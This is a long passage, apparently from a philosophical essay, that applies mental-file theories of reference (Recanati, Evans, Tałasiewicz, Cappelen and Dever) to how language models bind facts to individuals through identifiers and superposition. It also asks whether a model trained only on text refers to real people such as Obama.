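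An account without folders can also allow for matches that don't carry over from one pair to the next. If one card is in the same folder as a second, and the second is in the same folder as a third, then the first and third are in the same folder too. Similarity between vectors doesn't always carry over like this. Suppose three identifiers point in directions of 0, 40 and 80 degrees, and a model treats two as matching when the cosine of the angle between them is above 0.5. The first matches the second (0.77) and the second matches the third (0.77), but the first doesn't match the third (0.17). Since models confuse neighbouring identifiers, such cases could easily arise. Goodman and Gray's account allows coordination to fail to carry over, although they don't insist that it ever does.

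Jim Pryor's mental graphs, which Goodman's survey compares with Strawson's railway map, are similar in spirit. They have a node for each way of thinking of an object. If a fan wrongly thinks that a baseball team has two players called Bob, her graph has two nodes for one man, even if she associates the same things with each. Pryor allows that something in her brain may distinguish the nodes, but sees no reason why this must be part of what she thinks. This account fits a transformer well, because the mechanism can use identifiers to distinguish the nodes while the graph leaves them out and shows only that there are two nodes.

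Some file theorists still defend files. Clarke argues in *Mental Filing Systems* that an adequate theory needs neither a special representational relation nor a basic role for the thinker's links to objects. Goodman and Gray had dealt mainly with inferences at a single time, whereas Perry introduced files to explain how a belief persists. They take up persistence in *Mental Filing, Continued…*. Persistence matters less for binding identifiers, which last no longer than the text, but a lasting representation of Obama has to stay the same representation while training changes the weights.

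### A file with two parts

Tałasiewicz (2017), in *Mental Files. Triggering Mechanisms, Metadata and 'Discernibility of Identicals'*, argues that descriptivists and their opponents were answering different questions. Strawson and Searle agreed that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says. Their descriptivism was the claim that speakers need some mental content that identifies the bearer in order to use the name. Their opponents claim that a speaker must stand in some external relation to the bearer. Both claims can be true, and Strawson himself held that speakers could generally acquire their identifying knowledge only by a causal route that began with the object.

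Tałasiewicz gives each file an objectual part, which concerns the thing, and a metadata part, which concerns the file. The body of the objectual part holds all the information about the thing. The heading holds only what fixes the reference, so it contains a description in a descriptive file and is empty in a singular one. The metadata part records what triggered the opening of the file, in what circumstances, and which other files it has been linked to or merged with. This gives an answer to the puzzle of the moths. The woman's two files may contain the same information about the moth, but their metadata parts differ because she opened them on different occasions.

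The vectors for Alice and Bob split in much the same way. The numbers for the bicycle and the hat are objectual, and the identifier is metadata. A label made from order of mention records when the file was opened, which is what Tałasiewicz's metadata contains. The identifier can be false of Alice without doing harm because metadata about a file isn't a claim about the person.

But nothing in the vector corresponds to the heading. An empty heading and one containing a description might go with the same four numbers, because the heading determines what the file is about and the numbers determine only how the model retrieves it. The compromise also weakens descriptivism considerably. Tałasiewicz notes that the identifying content needn't be descriptive or even verbal, and a bare tag would then satisfy the descriptivist, though Searle and Strawson would probably have wanted more.

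In the later *Files are mental particulars*, Tałasiewicz defends real files against Goodman and Gray, arguing that their relational account can't explain finer distinctions that files explain easily. For example, a bare relation of togetherness has no place for metadata such as when a file was opened. Binding identifiers do seem to record this. However, when Alice's identifier is added to the vector for a country, neither part of the sum contains the other. The model has a set of tagged activations scattered across the text, which it brings together when a question requires it. Filing without files is the most accurate description of this arrangement, with the tags as part of the machinery. Tałasiewicz's division is still useful for describing what the tags are made from.

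### When the directions overlap

The example of Alice and Bob gave every property and identifier a direction at right angles to the others. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 such directions, and a model apparently represents many more things than that. It can do so by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which works because few of them are active at any one token. Researchers call this superposition, and it causes interference, because reading one direction also picks up a little of the others.

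Superposition weakens the reductive argument, because a vector no longer determines a single list of properties. Suppose three directions in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so that one step along each leads back to the starting point. One step along the first and one along the second then reach the same point as two steps along each of those and one along the third. The same vector therefore corresponds to two lists. A sparse autoencoder is trained to favor the shorter list, but researchers chose that criterion. The descriptivist can say that the right list is the one the later layers use. That is a reasonable answer, but it concedes that the vector is a description only once later layers use it as one.

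Superposition also casts doubt on the idea of a separate label. Suppose that the direction for owning a hat overlaps with Alice's identifier by 0.3. Reading her identifier from her own vector gives 1.3 while she has the hat and 1 after she loses it, so a change in her belongings has changed her label. Bob, who has a hat and a different identifier, scores 0.3. If he acquires three more things whose directions each overlap with Alice's identifier by 0.3, he scores 1.2, and a search for Alice's label will pick Bob over Alice when she has no hat.

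The interference may be small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If 100 random features are active at once, their overlaps partly cancel and typically add up to about 0.16, which is far too little to confuse two identifiers of strength 1. Interference could be larger within a single attention head. In Llama 2 7B, each head compares vectors of 128 numbers, and the same calculation gives a total of about 0.88. Training presumably avoids most of this by finding directions that overlap less than random ones. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps worked almost perfectly in short texts, so labels and contents are separate enough there. Labels crowded into a few dimensions could still interfere with one another in long lists.

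A more serious difficulty arises when one activation has to hold facts about two people. Suppose that Alice has only the bicycle and Bob has only the hat:

(1, 0; 1, 0) + (0, 1; 0, 1) = (1, 1; 1, 1)

If Alice has the hat and Bob has the bicycle, the sum is exactly the same:

(0, 1; 1, 0) + (1, 0; 0, 1) = (1, 1; 1, 1)

The list contains both belongings and both identifiers, but not who owns what. Added identifiers work only if each fact is at a different token, with its own vector. This may partly explain why models had such trouble with "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", where two facts have to be stored at one word. The missing pairing is also another reason to doubt that a list of properties amounts to a description. Describing the scene as "Someone has a bicycle and someone else has a hat" requires a way to keep the two people apart, which the list doesn't provide.

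A model can avoid the problem by giving each property a separate direction for each role. With one direction for "the current character has a bicycle" and another for "the previous character has a bicycle", the two arrangements give different vectors. The two slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found work something like this. But with a thousand properties and 20 characters, this method needs 20,000 directions, whereas adding identifiers to properties needs 1,020. The extra directions would mean much more superposition.

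With slots of this kind, the property's own direction shows whose property it is, so there is no separate identifier to subtract from the vector and move elsewhere. Experiments that add and subtract identifiers would find nothing, although the model would still keep Alice's belongings apart from Bob's. Two properties would belong to one person if they were in the same slot. This is still coordination in Goodman and Gray's sense, but comparing it to a label on a folder or a ticket for a coat would be misleading.

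## Whether a model trained on text is acquainted with anything

A model can use a label or a slot to keep Alice's facts together without those facts being about anybody. File theorists disagree about what else a file needs. Recanati says it needs acquaintance, a relation through which the thinker gains information from the object. A network that has only received text doesn't seem to be acquainted with Obama, let alone with an Alice whom a researcher made up for a test.

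### Why Recanati asks for acquaintance

Someone looking at Mont Blanc thinks that the peak is less than 4,000 metres high. Whether this thought is true depends on that particular mountain. If the thought were only that some peak is in view and is less than 4,000 metres high, any peak that low could make it true by being in view. Recanati argues that a purely descriptive thought loses the connection to the particular mountain. The contents of the thinker's mental file can't restore this connection, because they may all be wrong. The thought is about Mont Blanc because the thinker is looking at it.

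Bertrand Russell also required acquaintance, but he came to think that people have it only with themselves and their own sensations. A person can see Mont Blanc without recognising it, and Russell concluded that such a person knows it only as "the mountain I am seeing". Recanati rejects this inference because someone can be acquainted with one mountain both by sight and through its name without knowing that it is the same mountain. So a person can be acquainted with something and still be mistaken about which thing it is.

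Recanati counts testimony as indirect acquaintance, since nobody alive could have a file on Cicero if acquaintance required seeing or touching him. He quotes Peter Geach's account of how people today can use the name "Socrates". Plato knew Socrates, Aristotle knew Plato, Theophrastus knew Aristotle, and others passed the name on from there. Geach compares this to the Catholic doctrine that a man is a true bishop if a chain of consecrations runs from him back to the Apostles, whether or not anybody knows the chain. This is promising for language models, which can't trace where their text came from. Most people who talk about Socrates can't trace the name either, and on Geach's account they don't have to.

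Some philosophers are stricter, and accept only perception and memory as sources of acquaintance. On their view a text-only model has no files on particular people, but a historian who has only read about Cicero has no file on him either. The lack of such files is therefore not special to language models.

The boundary between acquaintance and description isn't sharp. Recanati adapts an example from Stephen Schiffer, in which someone sees huge footprints on a beach and says, "He must be a giant." It is unclear whether this thought is about a particular man or about whoever made the footprints. If the man is buried in the sand with one toe sticking out, it is hard to deny that the thought is about him. Homer is somewhere in between, since his poems are all we have of him. Recanati accepts that where acquaintance is doubtful, it is equally doubtful whether the thought is about a particular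 thing. A biography of Obama is also a trace he left, although other people shaped it.

### Opening a file in advance

Le Verrier could use the name "Neptune" when he knew the planet only as whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. Keith Donnellan denied that the name alone let him think about the planet itself. If a name could do that, Le Verrier would have learned a fact about the heavens, that Neptune was disturbing Uranus, just by choosing a word. Gareth Evans made a similar point with "Julius", a name he invented for whoever invented the zip. Someone who believes that Julius was rich has the same expectations as someone who believes that the inventor of the zip was rich. David Kaplan held instead that introducing a name lets people have new thoughts about its bearer, even if they know it only by description.

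Recanati treats acquaintance as what a file is for. A letterbox is for letters even before any arrive, and someone can likewise open a file before they are acquainted with its object, because they expect to be. The expectation justifies opening the file, but whether the file is about anything depends on whether the acquaintance comes about. Astronomers found Neptune, so Le Verrier's file was about Neptune, and Recanati is inclined to say that it had been from the start. Nobody found Vulcan, the planet Le Verrier had posited to explain Mercury's orbit, so his file on Vulcan was never about anything.

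Critics objected that a later discovery would then determine what an earlier thought was about, and that a relation to a future object gives the thinker no information now. In *Replies to my Critics*, Recanati barely defends the idea. He says he proposed it only tentatively and can accept either Evans's stricter view or a more permissive one like Kaplan's.

Recanati is firmer about the order in which the uses of files arose. His hypothesis is that people first had files for tracking what they perceived, and then began using them in new ways through language. A reader of *Madame Bovary* keeps a file on Emma by pretending to have heard about a real woman, and the pretence makes sense only because files normally hold information about real things. Other uses involve no pretence. Someone who hears "John didn't see a cat" has no particular cat in mind, but briefly uses something like a file to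 interpret the sentence.

Robin Jeshion thinks that files don't need acquaintance. For her, a file organises a thinker's information about one thing, and people start one only if the thing matters to them. People who talked about the Unabomber before he was identified were thinking about him in particular, because he mattered to them, whereas whoever left some footprints on a beach usually doesn't matter to the people who see them. Recanati replies that we generally expect to have dealings with what matters to us, so significance brings expected acquaintance with it. But someone may care a great deal about an ancestor whose records have all burned, and expect to learn nothing more.

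Jeshion's view doesn't require contact with the object, so it looks more favourable to language models, but it does require the object to be significant for the thinker's plans, projects or feelings. Saying that a model has these is at least as controversial as saying that it is acquainted with Obama. Binding experiments can show that a model organises information by individual, but not that the individual matters to it.

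Another option is to drop the relation to the world from the theory. People think about rainbows, phonemes, the sky and Zeus in much the same way as they think about their neighbours, and it would be surprising if a single relation connected them to all of these. On this proposal, a file is a kind of inner computational state, which psychology can describe without a general account of how thoughts connect to things. A binding identifier would then be a file if it passed the first four of the five marks, which concern only the file and its information. The fifth mark, that a file is about the source of its information, would no longer apply. This makes file theory much easier to apply to a model, but the theory can no longer explain why a file full of mistakes about Gödel is still about Gödel.

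### Lucie's credit score

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever keep the relation and try to extend it to machines. Their main example is an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit, which gives people credit scores between 1 and 1,000. Its makers trained it on millions of old cases, each scored by a human assessor. When Lucie applies for a mortgage, the network receives a list of about 100,000 numbers on her finances, her background and her social media accounts. It produces the number 550, and the bank turns her down as a high risk. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the number a verdict on Lucie, since her name plays hardly any part in the computation.

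Cappelen and Dever first consider a descriptivist answer. Let C stand for all the properties the system has collected. The output then means "something satisfying C is high risk", and the bank adds the assumption that Lucie satisfies C. They find this disturbing. C may contain so many properties, connected in such unfamiliar ways, that nobody can understand it, so nobody can check the bank's assumption. With so much information, some of it will also be false of Lucie, and if she fits only part of C, it is unclear whom the output is about.

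Cappelen and Dever therefore treat C as a mental file on Lucie. The file is about her because of some relation to her, even if everything in it is wrong. SmartCredit can't see her or hear about her in the ordinary way, but they think file theorists have relied too much on human examples. Creatures that learned everything by telepathy could presumably refer to Lucie too. So Cappelen and Dever think Recanati's term "epistemically rewarding" should cover any relation that plays the same role in another kind of system. Their test is to ask which relation would give the system's interpreters the most knowledge if we let it fix what the system refers to.

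They make this more specific with Evans's idea that a name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it. In Evans's example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Many years later another man settles there, and the older villagers mistake him for Turnip and call him that. At first most of what they associate with the name comes from the young man, so they are still talking about him and saying false things. As they see more of the newcomer, the old information matters less, and eventually "Turnip" refers to the newcomer. Some information counts for more, so the dominant source isn't necessarily the one that supplied the most items. In the same way, if Lucie is the dominant source of C, the score is about her, and any facts in C about other people are errors in her file.

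Cappelen and Dever state the rule for information that a system receives in training. This doesn't quite fit their own example, because the training cases were about other people and the system received Lucie's details only when she applied. The rule has to cover input the system receives in use. The distinction matters for a language model, because its information about Obama came mostly from training and its information about Alice came from the prompt.

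They also think that dominance depends partly on what interpreters care about. Suppose a system assesses the American economy from national data but comes to rely mainly on California's figures because they are the most useful for prediction. When it reports that the outlook is good, it may be accurate about California and fairly accurate about the country. Whether it refers to California or the country depends on whether its users want precise or more general knowledge. Similarly, a police system that receives records on a family of criminals might be assessing the guilt of the family or of its members, depending on what the police do with the answer.

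This makes reference depend much more on other people than it does in ordinary file theory. Perry's card on the woman from Ottumwa wouldn't become about her sister just because its readers had become more interested in the sister. If users' interests can redirect what a system refers to, two groups of users could perhaps make the same output about different things, and it is doubtful that the system has a subject matter of its own. SmartCredit also seems to lack most of what makes a file useful. As Cappelen and Dever describe it, it turns one list of numbers into one score, and nothing in it stands for Lucie while the information on her changes. They have described a body of information that is about its source, with or without a file, whereas binding identifiers perform some of a file's functions and may have no source.

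### Luke, the ants and the octopus

Unlike SmartCredit, a language model uses names, and names have a history of use. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic that happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, who is taking a logic class, reads the same sentence in an article and sends it as a text message. It is all he has ever heard about Peano, and it is false, because it was Gödel who proved this. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. The difference is that Luke's use of the name goes back to Peano through the people who used it before him, rather than anything Luke knows.

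A common argument holds that models can't refer because they receive only strings of symbols, and nothing in a string determines what it stands for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrate this with a clever octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might come to talk about coconuts just as those people do, but Bender and Koller think it wouldn't know what the word means, because it couldn't connect the word with coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings a model receives come from people who used them to talk about things. Plenty of speakers can't tell an elm from a beech, and their word "elm" still refers to elms. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and whose only contact with other people is through a screen of text. If he learned to converse through it, most of us would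 accept that he could refer to the mathematician Peano.

Izzy may seem to refer because he is a person who means something by what he writes. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that a speaker may need at least a slight, implicit intention to use words as the surrounding community does. They leave open whether models have this intention.

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no mental states and argues that the names they use refer anyway. Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If I like the sound of "Napoleon" and give the name to my pet aardvark, I don't meet this condition. Koch thinks that speakers need this intention only when they first learn a name, so that their later uses continue the earlier ones. After that, they only have to avoid deciding to use the name differently. For a model,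 training does what the intention does for people, because it adjusts the weights until the model uses words as they are used in the texts. Koch also adapts Evans's theory to models. The information that a model associates with a name is roughly the data it has stored on the words that occur around that name, and the name refers to whatever was the dominant source of the information held by the people who wrote the texts.

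Others have objected to the appeal to chains of communication. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to these human chains and proposes the intentions behind the model's design as a better source of meaning. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. Koch (2025), in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, defends the strategy against Green's alternative, which builds on the work of J. L. Austin.

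A weak point in Koch's argument is that training continues the pattern in which people use a name, and that pattern can combine several chains. If two men share a name and the texts don't clearly distinguish them, a model may learn to use the name in a way that fits neither man. The model had no intention that could go wrong, but its use doesn't continue either chain in particular. Koch's argument works best for names like "Barack Obama", where nearly all the chains lead to one man.

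Jessica Pepp's *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) begins from Donnellan's and Kripke's attacks on description theories. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes two kinds of meaning, one that words get from their users' beliefs and intentions and one that they get from the language itself. Human speech has both, but a model's output has only the second. If that is right, the word "Peano" can refer to Peano in a model's output because of facts about English, even if nothing inside the model is about Peano.

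### Photocopies and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, show how little a machine needs to produce names that refer. Suppose a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, which copies it by accident. "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, but only derivatively, because the biographer's use of the name did. Nobody would say that the photocopier has a file on Shakespeare, so a machine's words can refer even if the machine has none of the five marks.

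New sentences can also have derivative meaning. Lederman and Mahowald describe a program that replaces each name in a sentence with a random one. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the grammar of the original. If a program instead drew single words at random, each name would still refer, but a string that happened to read like a sentence would have no meaning as a sentence. They think language models can be like the first program, on a much larger scale.

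Names that a model invents are harder to explain as copies. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for the person, and state some facts under it. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Robespierre. No text in the training data used "Marion Starlight" for him, so the name can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether human intentions supplied it, either those of the people who gave feedback during training, of the model's creators, or of whoever wrote the prompt or reads the answer. They find the reader the most promising source, but are not convinced by Cappelen and Dever's version, which relies on the reader's gain in knowledge. Their counterexample is a species of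 frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" only on the night before a rainy day. People could learn the next day's weather from the croak, but the frog still wouldn't be using a word. They argue that it would be simpler to say that the model has beliefs and intentions, if having them only requires behaving in ways that beliefs and intentions explain well.

File theory suggests a view in between, on which training may have given the model a lasting representation of Robespierre and the prompt may have attached a new name to it. The new name would then refer to whoever the representation was already about, whether or not the model intended anything. Fit and source could also differ here. Robespierre's ally Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died on the same day, so a careless description of Robespierre might fit Saint-Just better. An interchange intervention could help, by putting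 the activation at "Marion Starlight" into a prompt about someone else. If the model then recalled facts about Robespierre that the story hadn't mentioned, the new name would be giving access to the model's record of him. If the model's answers instead followed whichever man best fitted the story so far, a descriptivist would have the better account.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think that none of these arguments can succeed without intentions. When someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, "bat" can stand for an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which the speaker meant. If she meant the animal, and everyone else can see that the thing in the window is a cricket bat, she has said something false. Pronouns raise the same problem. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either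 woman may be wearing the glasses, and either may own them. Speakers can rely on what someone else meant, as when Sita repeats a remark about a bat without knowing which kind it concerned, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that this is rare. On their view, if a model produced the sentence about the glasses, there would be no fact about what it had said.

Interpretability research partly answers the example of the glasses. The activation at "she" may carry Maya's identifier and not Sita's, and swapping the identifier may change what the model writes next. Mandelkern and Linzen make a similar point about "kiwi", since the language model BERT represents the different senses of an ambiguous word in different regions of its activation space. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that an identifier isn't an intention to talk about anybody, and that a set of marks has no standing meaning without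 speakers who have intentions.

But even if they are right about outputs, models may have files. The woman watching moths in her kitchen doesn't intend her visual system to open a file on each one, and it does so whether or not she says anything. So a model might have files even if its words meant nothing, and whether its representations are about something is a separate question from whether its sentences say something. A photocopier, for example, produces words that refer but has no files.

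### Obama's many reporters

When a model recalls that Obama was born in Honolulu, it uses information from many writers, most of whom got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Obama. By Recanati's standard, this can count as acquaintance through testimony. The acquaintance is more limited than most people's, and the model gets no new information after training stops, but a person who stops following the news still has a file on Obama. Models that take images also have a visual channel. The feature for Rosalind Franklin in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to pictures of her, and Recanati's own file on Mont Blanc draws partly on photographs.

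Recanati classifies files by their function, which is to store information gained through acquaintance. Training adjusts a model's weights to predict text, and the same process produces its representations of Obama and of the fictional Emma Bovary. Recanati thinks that people can have files on fictional characters only because they have files on real things, and training on text gives real things no such priority. But what people write about Obama depends a great deal on what he did, so storing information that came from him helps the model predict that text. A child who picked up gossip about politicians and soap-opera characters, and never learned which were real, would still be talking about the politicians when she repeated the gossip about them. So the argument from function is a reason to doubt that what the model stores is a file in Recanati's sense, but not to doubt that it is about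 Obama.

The dominant source is harder to identify for obscure people. Evans's villagers had a file on one man and then filled it with information from another. A model usually reads its training text in mixed order, so a record on two people with the same name draws on both from the beginning. Further training on newer text would be closer to the villagers' case. Evans would ask which source is dominant, whereas Recanati said in the case of Peter and the duplicate Jo that the mixed file referred to neither. Counting documents wouldn't identify the dominant source, since dominance isn't just a matter of quantity. Researchers could retrain a small model without the texts on one of the two people and see how much of the record was left, but they would still have to decide which facts mattered most.

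Having a source isn't enough for having a file either. A chain leads back to a real person who appears on only one web page, just as one leads back to Obama. But in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model that had read one biography per person generally couldn't retrieve a person's employer from their name. Text about someone can therefore leave traces of that person in the weights without giving the model a usable record of them.

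### Alice without an Alice

The identifiers in binding experiments are not about anyone. Feng and Steinhardt drew their names and countries at random, so a sentence saying that Alice lives in France did not describe a real Alice. But suppose that a user whose sister is called Alice has seen her bicycle, and truthfully types "Alice keeps her bicycle in the shed". This is ordinary testimony about a particular woman, yet the model computes the same activations as it would if the same words were about an invented Alice. On Recanati's view, the identifier can be about someone in one conversation and about nobody in the other, with no difference inside the model.

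An agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks, could also open a file in advance. If an office manager asks it to prepare an account for a receptionist the company has yet to hire, it may start a record before there is anyone for it to be about. When Priya gets the job and writes to the agent, her messages go into that record. Recanati suggested, and later partly abandoned, an idea that implies the record was about Priya all along. On Evans's stricter view, it was at first only a record of whoever would get the job. If the company never hires anyone, the record, like Le Verrier's file on Vulcan, isn't about anything.

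Recanati would still call that a file. He separates the vehicle of a thought, which is in the head, from the thought's content. When Le Verrier thought that the discovery of Vulcan would make him famous, he used a vehicle designed for thinking about a particular object. Using it presupposed that he stood in the right relation to some planet. Because the presupposition was false, the file had no reference, and on this view the thought had no content about a particular planet. The made-up Alice is more like Emma Bovary, or the cat that John didn't see, because neither the researcher nor the model has mistaken her for a real woman.

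Recanati explains people's uses of this last kind as new functions of a system that began in perception. A text-only model has no perception. Its identifiers developed from text written by people whose files began in perception, so the identifiers' function is at best second-hand. Someone who took the functional definition strictly could conclude that the identifiers aren't files, only devices that work like them.

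That seems too strict for empty identifiers, because whether a model had a file would then depend on whether the user had a sister. Reference can reasonably depend on this, since it is a relation to something outside the model. But a file is also supposed to explain how a thinker combines facts and keeps two things apart, and the identifier does this equally well whether or not the sister exists. It makes more sense to say that the model has the same kind of file in both cases, and that the file is empty when there is no sister.
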